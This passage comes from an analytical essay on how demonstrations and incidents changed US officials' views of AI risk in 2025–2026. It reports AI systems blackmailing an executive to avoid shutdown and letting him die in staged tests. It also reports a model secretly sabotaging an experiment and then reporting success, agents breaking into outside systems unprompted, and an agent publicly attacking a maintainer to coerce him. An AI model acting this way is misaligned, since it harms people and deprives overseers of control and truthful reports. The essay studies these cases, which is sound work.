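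The players' backgrounds may also affect the result. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) describes games at RAND in the 1950s in which mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons and social scientists held back. An official who watched only one of these groups could have drawn conclusions about nuclear war that depended mostly on who was playing.

There are also too few cases. The table has twelve rows, but seven yes-or-no features can combine in 128 ways. Anyone filling it in also knows how each case turned out, which makes it easy to call a remedy "ready and affordable" once somebody has adopted it.

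Organisers wrote much of the record, too. RAND's *A focus on gaming for research*, a brochure about its own services, traces the idea for the hotline between Washington and Moscow to a RAND game in 1961. The two governments set up the hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had given them a much more pressing reason to do so. A Pentagon fund spent $10 million a year on wargames, and when senior leaders asked what they were getting for the money, its managers defended the fund in an article for the Modern War Institute. They cited a commander who had told Congress that his own game had changed his planning, which may well be true.

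The most famous endorsement has the same problem. Admiral Chester Nimitz, a graduate of the Naval War College, said that its games had covered the war with Japan so thoroughly that nothing in it was a surprise except the kamikaze attacks. Advocates still cite this, most recently in War Room (2026). It can't be literally true, because the war began with a surprise attack on Pearl Harbor, even though the Navy had rehearsed such an attack nine years earlier. The games probably did prepare officers for the distances and supply problems of the Pacific, but that is a more modest claim.

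### A fairer sample

A researcher could avoid much of this by choosing the exercises before finding out what they led to. She might take every game in an archive from a given decade, list the decisions each one was relevant to, and follow those decisions for, say, two years. One group of assistants would record the features of each game without knowing what happened next, and another would look for changes in policy without knowing who had played. She would also need to compare these with similar decisions that no game had addressed, because governments also change policy without games.

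The Hoover Institution built its online archive partly to allow this kind of analysis across many games, but an archive contains only what people kept and governments released. GAO's *Defense Analysis* (2023), a review by the US Congress's auditors of Pentagon wargames from 2017 to 2021, identified barriers to accessing the data even inside the department. The Pentagon has its own repository, and War on the Rocks reports that three quarters of the repository's users looked at games their own organisation had not sponsored. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the games changed anyone's mind.

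If 10% of games without senior players and 25% of games with them changed a decision, a researcher would need about 100 games of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Even then, senior officials might choose to play when a decision is already close, which would make their presence look more important than it is.

A lottery would deal with that problem. A sponsor could invite twice as many officials as there are places, draw the players at random, and ask everybody the same questions before the game, just after it and a year later. The answers from officials who lost the draw would show how much opinions had changed without the game. The questions would have to go to individuals, because players often disagree about what a game showed. Becca Wasser, who ran a gaming laboratory at a Washington think tank, made this point to Gordon in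 *Pentagon Needs to Do Better Job of Tracking Wargames, Report Finds*. The study would cost little compared with a large exercise, but sponsors who need to show that their games work have a reason not to run it.

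## Claude Mythos: showing officials a real AI capability

In the spring of 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, brought a box of test tubes to a White House briefing to show officials what AI could help someone make. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the tubes contained ingredients that could cause a pandemic if assembled correctly, and that a chatbot had supplied the recipe.

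That October, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that asked AI developers to evaluate the safety of their models and report on those with potential military uses. The order also addressed how sellers of synthetic DNA should screen their customers' orders, which is roughly what an official who believed Casagrande would have wanted. But ChatGPT had already made AI a priority in Washington, and the order covered much more than biology, so the timing is only weak evidence that he changed anyone's mind. His test tubes also showed only that someone could get the ingredients, not that a novice with a chatbot could turn them into a virus. Donald Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*.

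Three years after Casagrande's briefing, a different set of officials learned of an AI system that could carry out the dangerous task itself.

### Mythos reaches Washington

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos but gave access only to a group of trusted partners, through an initiative called Project Glasswing. Anthropic said that Mythos, if a user told it to, could find and exploit zero-day flaws in every major operating system and web browser. (A zero-day flaw is one that the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed.) The model could also chain several flaws together in a single attack. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes how federal agencies and companies around the world then scrambled to get access.

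Outsiders can check a claim like this fairly easily. A browser company that receives a report of a flaw can run the attack on its own computers to see whether it works. As in Eligible Receiver 97, nobody has to trust an umpire. OpenAI soon gave selected companies and agencies a preview of a model with similar abilities. That made the danger harder to dismiss as one company's boast, but it also meant that restricting access to Mythos would not remove the danger.

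Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with the heads of large financial firms to work out what Mythos might do to the banks. A White House briefing helped alarm Vice-President JD Vance. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves new medicines. By early May the White House was considering an executive order that would give the government a formal role in vetting new models before release.

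The White House planned to publish an order on 21 May at a signing ceremony with technology executives, but withdrew it at the last minute. CSIS attributes the delay to doubts among Trump and his senior advisers and to opposition from technology executives. On 2 June, Trump signed a softer version that asked developers to give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release. A leaked draft had asked for 90 days. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the order also encouraged early access for some operators of critical infrastructure.

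CSIS notes that the earlier version of the order had also proposed only voluntary sharing, so the industry did not turn a mandatory review into a voluntary one, as people sometimes say. The government lost up to 60 days of early access, but no legal power. Most of the big developers had already agreed to let a Commerce Department centre test their models before release, so the order largely extended an existing practice to more agencies.

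The most practical part of the order was a clearinghouse at the Treasury, where companies and agencies would work together to find software flaws and distribute fixes. This was a sensible response to what Mythos had shown. The order also set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability, and the results would determine which models the early-access arrangement covered. Mythos faced other limits too. Anthropic was still confining it to trusted partners, and further restrictions followed in June.

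Congress also saw the model in a closed-door demonstration, after which Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, called it "scary". Like Reagan's diary entry about *The Day After*, his comment is better evidence of how he felt than of a change in what he believed.

### How far officials changed their minds

The Wall Street Journal's reporting describes a shift in what senior officials believed. CSIS concluded in June that worries about Mythos had done "very little to change the overall approach of the administration". These accounts are compatible because the Journal's is mostly about beliefs and CSIS's is about policy.

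Vance is the best individual case because his earlier view is on record, any change can be dated to within a couple of months, and Anthropic is not the only source for it. A few weeks after taking office, he told a summit in Paris that the future would be won "by building" and not "by hand-wringing about safety". His later conduct is weaker evidence of a change, because the administration he belonged to later chose a voluntary scheme. He may also have changed his mind about something fairly narrow, since a person can consistently think that most talk of AI safety is hand-wringing and that a tool for breaking into banks is an emergency.

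The government's treatment of Anthropic is stronger evidence about officials as a group. In about March 2026, the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", which effectively blacklisted it. Axios reported that two months later the White House was working on guidance that would let agencies get around the designation and use Anthropic's new models. Officials probably wouldn't have done this for a company the administration had publicly punished unless they believed that Mythos could do much of what Anthropic said. But they would have done the same if they simply wanted a powerful tool, so this doesn't show that they had become more worried about AI in general.

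David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser, thought people were overreacting to Mythos, and nothing in the demonstration showed he was wrong. The model was as useful to companies looking for flaws in their own software as it was to attackers. Which side would gain more depended on who got access first and how quickly companies could install fixes. An official could accept everything Anthropic had said about Mythos and still expect that software engineers would be busy for a few months and computers would then be safer.

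Raw Story reported in September that some Republicans suspected salesmanship. Trump's allies in Silicon Valley saw the warnings as a ploy by the leading companies to lock in regulations that would favour them, according to *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026). Anthropic did have a commercial interest in people thinking its model was extraordinary.

Anthropic's commercial interest in the claim matters less if others can check it. Suppose an official puts a 10% probability on Mythos being as capable as Anthropic says. She thinks the company would be 90% likely to make such an announcement if the model were that good, and 60% likely if it were fairly ordinary. The announcement then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raises her probability only to about 14%. Next, a browser company confirms a set of serious flaws that its own engineers had missed for years, which is evidence that hardly depends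 on Anthropic's motives. If she thinks this was 90% likely with a model that good and 5% likely with an ordinary one, the ratio is 18, and her probability rises to 75%.

The same reasoning gives much less support to Anthropic's wider warnings. Engineers can't quickly check the claim that advanced AI might kill everyone, so the speaker's honesty and judgement matter a great deal. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the company repeated this warning in the prospectus for its planned share sale. This counts a little against the theory that the warnings are salesmanship, since few investors want to hear that a product could threaten humanity's existence. But lawyers encourage companies to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus, because doing so protects them if something goes wrong.

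### Break-ins that nobody ordered

Mythos had found and exploited flaws when someone told it to. By September, members of Congress also had evidence from a series of incidents that summer in which AI systems got into other people's computers without being told to.

*Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) describes two cases involving OpenAI's agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. In one, a swarm of agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In the other, in May, agents broke into a German website and used it as a message board for each other. Reuters revealed the German case on 4 September and reported that OpenAI officials had known about it for weeks. Meta also disclosed a testing incident.

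Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models had entered outside systems without authorisation during security tests. In an assessment published in September, it explained that the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected the models to the internet. The company still judged that the models had behaved badly, because they had discounted signs that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment.

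These four break-ins are direct evidence about whether developers can control their models, which the Mythos demonstration barely touched. Even if human carelessness caused them, as a sceptic could reasonably argue, the models got into real companies' systems, and the people responsible for containing the models had failed to do so. To estimate how often that control fails, one would also need to know how many tests the company ran.

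The response in Congress reflected this difference. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed a bill to require developers to build a "kill switch" into AI systems so that a human could shut them down. A kill switch could plausibly stop an agent that is doing something nobody asked for, but it would do little about a criminal using Mythos, because the criminal would not want to shut it down. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in October that he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

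Even so, the incidents did not immediately get Congress's full attention. On 4 September, when the Hugging Face attack was already public, Irwin found that politicians were busy with other things, and the Senate was on holiday until the 14th. The main new development over the next week was a post on social media, and at the end of that week Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, described members frantically looking for answers.

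### Warnings from inside the companies

Jacob Coxon resigned after four months as a researcher at Anthropic and gave up his shares. On 8 September he wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before 2030. Several current employees, including Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed with him. Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action.

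Coxon claimed both that people at Anthropic believed AI might kill everyone and that they were right. He had better evidence for the first claim, because he was well placed to know what people there believed, and his colleagues' replies confirmed that at least some of them held this view. He had made a personal sacrifice to speak, which makes him more credible than an executive with a product to sell, but he could be sincere and still be wrong.

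One resignation is also less surprising than it looks. If a company had 3,000 employees, and each had a one in a thousand chance of resigning in protest in a given year, there would be a 95% chance that at least one did. A member of Congress who hears about that resignation doesn't hear from the 2,999 employees who stayed. The current employees who supported Coxon are therefore better evidence than his resignation, and they had less reason to embarrass their employer.

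Some members of Congress discounted the warning. A senior Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. This lawmaker still supported a special committee on AI, partly so that staff on other committees would not have to spend time learning the subject.

The clearest declared change of mind came from Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan and an ally of Trump. He said that a warning by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had convinced him that "we must slow down development" so that government could catch up. Rogers named a cause, his statement is dated, and it contradicts the leader of his party. But he was running in a swing state less than two months before an election. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump,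 AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), 55% of respondents thought it would be good to slow AI development. Amodei, his voters, or both may have persuaded him.

Several of that week's proposals were not new. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar had announced their plan to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) before Coxon wrote anything, and Lieu already had his kill-switch bill. The warnings mostly gave a larger audience to people who already had proposals, much as the attacks of 2001 did for the designers of Dark Winter.

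The House was due to sit for only four more days before the November election, and Republican leaders showed no sign of treating AI as urgent. Mike Johnson, the speaker, said on 13 September that he would recall the House "if we had the solution", but that Congress should not rush into rules it did not understand. He wanted Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the main AI companies to meet first.

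### Trump and the accord

Speaking in Ireland the same day, Trump dismissed the warnings, blaming them on "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that two days later he wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. It was a little unclear whom he meant, since by then the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business were among those asking for restraint.

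By contrast, senior members of his administration had met almost daily in recent months to plan possible guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (17 September 2026). Officials who favoured some kind of safeguard were already at work, so the White House did not simply change from one view to another that autumn. Those officials had to win over the president or find something he would sign.

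*White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) reported on 25 September that Trump still wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Four days later, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out what the companies agreed to. There were to be four layers of control:

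1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports.

The companies could not be punished for breaking the agreement. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves.

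The accord was less of a reversal than it appears. Sacks had been arguing that companies that thought AI was moving too fast should slow themselves down without involving Washington, and Johnson had said much the same. The accord put that argument into practice. Sacks celebrated it as the companies "accepting responsibility", while Amodei, who had wanted more, called it "a start". Trump could sign it without giving up the position he had defended in public two weeks earlier. He did not have to admit that the danger was greater than he had claimed, and nothing he said that day suggests he thought it was.

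### What moved the White House

No account of the accord establishes why Trump signed it, but its wording offers a clue. The companies promised to ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". That closely matches the summer's break-ins but not Mythos, which hacked when a user intended it to. The accord also mentioned cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, so older worries about what people might do with AI had not disappeared. But if Mythos had been the main concern, the accord would probably say more about who may use a model and less about models doing things nobody asked for.

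The election, five weeks away, probably affected the timing. Local opposition to data centres was already a problem for Republicans, and 73% of respondents in the Reuters/Ipsos poll worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Trump used the same event to defend building more data centres. An agreement with the companies let him respond to the public's worries without passing a law or offending an industry whose executives were large donors. In 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who signed the accord, had given $25 million with his wife to a political committee aligned with Trump.

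Johnson's suggestion of a meeting may explain the form the accord took. The signing followed a private lunch with the executives, and Johnson joined Trump on the White House driveway afterwards to talk to reporters. The companies' public requests for regulation in September mattered too, at least by making it awkward for them to refuse a mild agreement to restrain themselves.

The evidence is better for what caused the next step. On 4 October Trump, who had just ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", announced a "Super Intelligence Force". *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would lead it. About a week later the force told AI companies to report any rogue behaviour by their products and correct it at once. *Trump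 AI directive sparks questions* (Gold 2026) traces this first action to an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman.

This is the closest link between an event and a government action in the episode. The incident was specific, the action followed soon afterwards and addressed the same problem, and the account does not depend on Anthropic, which had no obvious reason to want the publicity. But the event was an accident, not a demonstration. A few stray visa applications did far less harm than Mythos could have done, but the government received them directly.

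The force held its first meeting by mid-October. It commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, and asked Emil Michael, one of its vice-chairmen, to set up a system for reporting incidents (Hashim and Irwin, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, 2026). It was working to a 120-day timetable (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

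### Auditors by New Year's Eve

On 3 December, members of the task force met the six companies and agreed dates for carrying out the accord. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company has until 31 December to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have their board committees meet by then.

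The White House opposed regulation in mid-September, and the companies agreed to outside auditors on 29 September. The only addition in early December was a date, so whatever made the auditors acceptable to Trump had done so before anyone voted. Even with that date, the arrangement does not amount to regulation. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies will also hire their own auditors.

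The Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, which may have encouraged officials to set the dates. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a wave of promised investigations, and an administration that expects them in January has a good reason to want auditors in place by December. However, the force's 120-day timetable would have run out in February anyway, so it might well have chosen similar dates after a Republican victory.

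The published documents may understate how much had changed in practice. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the MONITOR Act, a Senate bill that would require developers to have a licence to release an advanced model, and says this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. If this is right, the government was by then approving releases informally, which is close to the licensing that Hassett suggested in the spring and the June order left out. CSIS's judgement that Mythos had changed little would then have been fair in June but out of date by December.

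Outsiders struggled to check this because much of the process was private. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which asked the White House to release its framework for reviewing frontier models and argued that Congress needed it to write laws. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about the centre's independence. Informal control like this can be strict, but a president can drop it without telling anyone.

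Mythos probably contributed to these arrangements indirectly. In the spring it convinced officials that AI models could seriously threaten computer networks, and some of them spent the following months planning a response. When models began breaking into systems by themselves, officials already believed such models could do real damage, and they might otherwise have seen the incidents as embarrassing software faults. If the incidents had not happened, the White House might have kept to its June order, which asked for 30 days of access but not for auditors. The sequence of events fits this explanation, but we can't test whether either Mythos or the incidents would have been enough alone.

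By early December, three substantial bills were before Congress or in draft. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The strictest, the SAFE AI Act, was also the only one with a Republican sponsor. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how quickly models' capabilities may grow. The commerce secretary's power to order emergency halts would take effect almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures would not take effect for 18 months.

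## Staged AI misbehaviour and role-played AI crises

The officials who worried about Claude Mythos in 2026 had learned what a model could do when instructed. A year earlier, Anthropic had tested whether a model would turn on the people it worked for without being told to. Rather than wait for this to happen in a real office, its researchers put the model in a fictional one.

### The blackmail experiment

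The best-known scenario is set at Summit Bridge, a fictional company where an AI system monitors the email. In The Next Web's retelling, *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), the model finds out that an executive, Kyle Johnson, is about to shut it down and is having an affair, and it can then write to him.

In an earlier version, which Anthropic published in May 2025 with its model Claude Opus 4, the man with the secret was an engineer. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, reports that the researchers encouraged the model to consider the long-term consequences of its responses. They left it only two real options, accepting its replacement or attempting blackmail, and it usually chose blackmail.

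In June the researchers published similar tests of 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. DeepSeek's rate, which Nolan calls the lowest, is the lowest only of these five. VentureBeat's *Anthropic study* gives a range of 65% to 96% for leading models that faced both a threat of replacement and a conflict over goals. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini blackmailed in 9% and 1% of runs, in a version that the researchers had adapted because both models kept misreading the original.

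In a more extreme test, the executive's life was in danger and the model could cancel the emergency alert that would save him. Most of the models would let him die if he planned to replace them and his agenda conflicted with their goal. Anthropic called this set-up "extremely contrived".

In one variant, the researchers also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in about 7% of those where it wrote that it was being tested. This counts against the idea that the model was only playing along with an obvious test, although a model's written reasoning is not a reliable guide to what drives its behaviour.

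### Something to show policymakers

A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team later told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the exercise was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The team wanted to make misalignment, the risk of AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend, salient to people who had never thought about it. That aim is mostly about attention, but people who have never thought about a danger may well form their first beliefs about it when they hear a story like this one.

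Congress heard the story within days, when Anthropic's head of policy, Jack Clark, testified on 25 June 2025 before the House select committee that had simulated a war over Taiwan two years earlier. In *Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2025) argued that the United States could win the race to build powerful AI but also had to "get safety right". The hearing was mostly about China. Its transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2025), lists 16 members as present.

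The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who watched the video for *Congress Asks Better Questions*, reports that Clark raised the blackmail findings in his opening statement. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, returned to them, asking whether an AI system might use his bank information against him. Clark said no, because companies were doing and publishing this research. Dunn also asked about "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until something activates them. He ended by saying he was "not sure" he felt "a lot better".

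The experiment clearly worried Dunn, but his earlier view is not on record, and he expressed unease more than a belief about how likely any outcome is. Other members at the hearing had their own concerns. Raja Krishnamoorthi opened with a film clip about a rogue AI army and was already working on a bill to require advanced AI to be aligned with human values. Nathaniel Moran, who later co-sponsored the kill-switch bill of 2026, asked about AI systems that conduct their own research. So his interest in the subject predates that summer's break-ins, but nothing connects it to the blackmail experiment.

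The story also changed as people passed it on. Betsy Atkins, who chairs Google Cloud's advisory board, said on Fox Business that all the models had "burrowed into systems they were not authorized to get access to". In the blackmail test, however, the fictional company had given the model access to its email. Viewers could easily have concluded that the models had hacked into systems, which this experiment did not support.

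David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, responded to the study on the same channel. He knew about it in some detail, but it had not persuaded him. According to Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*, he said the study's designers had set out to get a headline.

A real incident produced a much stronger reaction. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation and gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. The clearest trace of the experiment in Congress is a few worried questions at a hearing about something else. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because AI was far more capable by the time of the break-in, and the blackmail story may have made some members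 more ready to believe what they heard.

### Nothing surprising happened

In December 2024, before the experiment, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes predicted something like Sacks's reaction. Byrnes thinks that advanced AI could well cause human extinction, so he wasn't trying to belittle the evidence for it. In his argument, an optimist who understands how AI systems work is shown a model doing something alarming. She can work out why from its training data and instructions, and there will always be an explanation, since algorithms follow their code. She concludes that nothing surprising has happened, and since she wasn't worried before, she sees no reason to start.

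Suppose she puts a 5% probability on the claim that AI more capable than people would escape human control. She thinks a model in the Summit Bridge scene would be 95% likely to blackmail if the claim is true and 90% likely if it is false. Her likelihood ratio is about 1.06, so by Bayes' rule her probability rises to 5.3%. A newcomer might also start at 5% but assume that a company's products generally do what the company wants. He might put the chance of blackmail at 80% if the claim is true and 20% if it is false, which gives a ratio of 4 and raises his probability to about 17%.

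Byrnes noticed that almost any behaviour seems obvious once somebody has explained it, so the optimist may have arrived at her 90% afterwards. Researchers could check this by describing the scene to her and asking for a forecast before they tell her the result. If she says 90%, her indifference to the result is justified, but if she says 10%, she needs to explain why the result doesn't move her.

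Byrnes also noted that people are optimistic for different reasons. Some are mistaken about how algorithms behave, others about how people or institutions behave, and many have never considered these questions together. A demonstration of a model's behaviour can correct only a mistake about models. Someone who believes that no company would release a dangerous system, or that the government would step in, learns nothing about either from what a model does to a fictional executive. Byrnes doubted that anything short of real deaths would refute that kind of belief. He still thought demonstrations were probably worth doing for the people they would surprise.

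I think the argument is right about extinction but proves less about smaller questions.

An engineer who expected models to blackmail people in such circumstances still needs to know how often those circumstances will arise. A company deciding whether to give an AI agent access to its email can use the finding even if nobody there finds it surprising.

### The charge of contrivance

Sacks said the researchers had rewritten the prompt more than 200 times to get the result, that they had left blackmail as "the only logical result", and that a year later nobody had seen such behaviour outside a test.

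The more scenes a researcher tries, the more likely it is that at least one will lead a model to blackmail someone. If only 2% of possible scenes did so, a researcher who tried 200 would have a 98% chance of finding at least one. So finding one is very little evidence of how common they are. The later results are harder to explain away. A rate of 96% over many runs isn't luck, and a scene that worked only because of some quirk in Claude should not have worked on models from Google, OpenAI and xAI.

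*Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* replies that these tests show that a behaviour exists and which framings elicit it, and are not meant to show how a model usually behaves. It also suggests measuring how long people take to elicit the behaviour. This would make the effort Sacks complained about informative, because a model that blackmails only after 200 rewrites is presumably safer than one that does so after five.

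His second complaint, about logic, is the weakest. The model could have accepted its replacement, and later versions of Claude did. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic retrained its models. The researchers trained an experimental version of Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of good advice to people facing ethical dilemmas. Its average rate of misbehaviour on three staged tests, including the blackmail one, fell from 22% to about 1%, although the examples looked nothing like the tests. If blackmail had been the only logical response, training the model to give good advice would not have made it so rare.

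However, the same work supports Sacks's claim that the AI was not scheming. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that Claude had treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AI characters in stories tend to. In a related test, Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the scene had a different name. LawAI, a legal research group, reads the transcripts differently. In one run, GPT-4.5 reasoned that its best strategic move was to use what it knew about Johnson's private life as leverage, and LawAI compares this to a guilty mind in criminal law. LawAI claims only that the threat and the incentives are the best guide to what the models did, not that the models have real intentions.

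A real Kyle Johnson would care little whether the system blackmailing him was scheming or acting out a thriller, but the distinction matters for predicting how AI systems will behave. If the behaviour came from stories, better stories should reduce it, and in one of Anthropic's experiments, training on fiction about well-behaved AI and on documents about Claude's principles cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. A low rate can mislead, however. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenes like the test, had a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations more often than later models did. An official who saw only that rate would have trusted the model too much.

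Some criticism has come from inside government. In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, several of them at Britain's AI Security Institute, published *Lessons from a Chimp*, which compares research on scheming AI with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. They argued that the ape researchers had relied too much on anecdotes, read human traits into animals and lacked a clear theory, and that AI researchers risked doing the same. The warning is fair, because the field's best-known result comes from a story about an affair. Researchers can address the problem by varying the scenarios, counting how often each outcome occurs and letting other people repeat the work.

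### Variation, replication and real use

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, partly did this with newer models and new scenarios. In one scenario, an AI agent working on a research project at an AI company objects to an experiment, but the project's leader overrules it. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly arranged for the experiment to have no effect, then reported that all had gone well. It admitted what it had done only when the leader asked direct questions.

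Lynch and colleagues ran this scene 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs and hid the interference in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid its interference once. The other ten models never did, though most sometimes interfered openly, so the scene did not force any model to deceive its employer.

The figures are rough, since a model that never misbehaves in 20 runs could still have a true misbehaviour rate of up to about 16%. The researchers were also looking for failures and developed this scene largely with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so another model may have behaved well only because nobody had found a version in which it would misbehave. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. It hid its interference in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, too small a difference to show whether suspecting a test changed its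 behaviour.

None of this is independent replication. Aengus Lynch also led the 2025 study, and two of his four co-authors work at Anthropic, though another works at the AI Security Institute. The team did publish the models' transcripts, which makes the work easier to check than most of the wargames in this history, whose records stayed secret for decades.

Lynch and colleagues point to a case outside tests, involving an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. After a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular piece of charting software, rejected code the agent had submitted, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. This was an attempt to coerce a real person, and nobody had built the situation to provoke it, though it wasn't blackmail because the agent had no secret to threaten him with. An agent's owner can also shape its temperament through standing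 instructions. The incident still counts against Sacks's third complaint, as do the break-ins of summer 2026.

One case cannot establish a rate, because nobody knows how many other agents had their code rejected and did nothing. The staged tests give precise rates, but for situations that may never occur. Developers could search records of real use for situations like the staged ones and count how often the models misbehaved.

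### What would change a sceptic's mind

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock helped to found, brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics to debate its risks. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, published in March 2024, reports the results. The worried participants were all specialists, and most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The median worried participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%. After weeks of reading and argument, neither group had moved far towards the other.

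The participants then looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers by 2030 would most change their minds. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute estimated that learning the answer would close about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of twenty.

That figure is discouraging for anyone planning a demonstration, but it is an average over both possible answers. If the participants thought a positive finding unlikely, such a finding could move the sceptics much further than one point. This crux also concerns what AI can do, so a blackmail test, which is about what a model is inclined to do, would not have settled it.

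The two groups' forecasts were closer when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, including a large fall in population or very low wellbeing. The typical sceptic put the probability at 30% and the typical worried participant put it at 40%. Much of the dispute was therefore about how quickly harm would occur and what counts as a catastrophe, and a staged scene in a fictional office has little bearing on either.

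Individual sceptics have sometimes been more specific about what would change their minds. One who debated Byrnes said that no number of examples of an AI pursuing a goal people had given it would persuade him. He would reconsider if a system trained only to predict text began single-mindedly pursuing goals by itself. This is useful to researchers because they can see which experiment would be worth running for him.

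Lynch and colleagues, who are worried about AI misbehaviour, write that how much a transcript should change anyone's view of real-world risk depends on whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use and whether the model would behave the same way there. Sacks would probably accept both conditions. His remark about the lack of real cases implies that he would count real cases as evidence, but when agents broke into real companies' systems that summer, he still argued that AI companies should restrain themselves without involving Washington. He may have come to see the danger as greater without changing his view of who should deal with it, as many senators did over the power grid in 2012.

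### Playing through an AI crisis

A role-played crisis could in principle persuade the people whom Byrnes thought a staged test could not. An official who is confident that companies would stop in time, or that governments would cooperate, can watch capable people try to do so in a game and fail. She can learn much less about AI itself, because the designers or umpires decide what the AI does.

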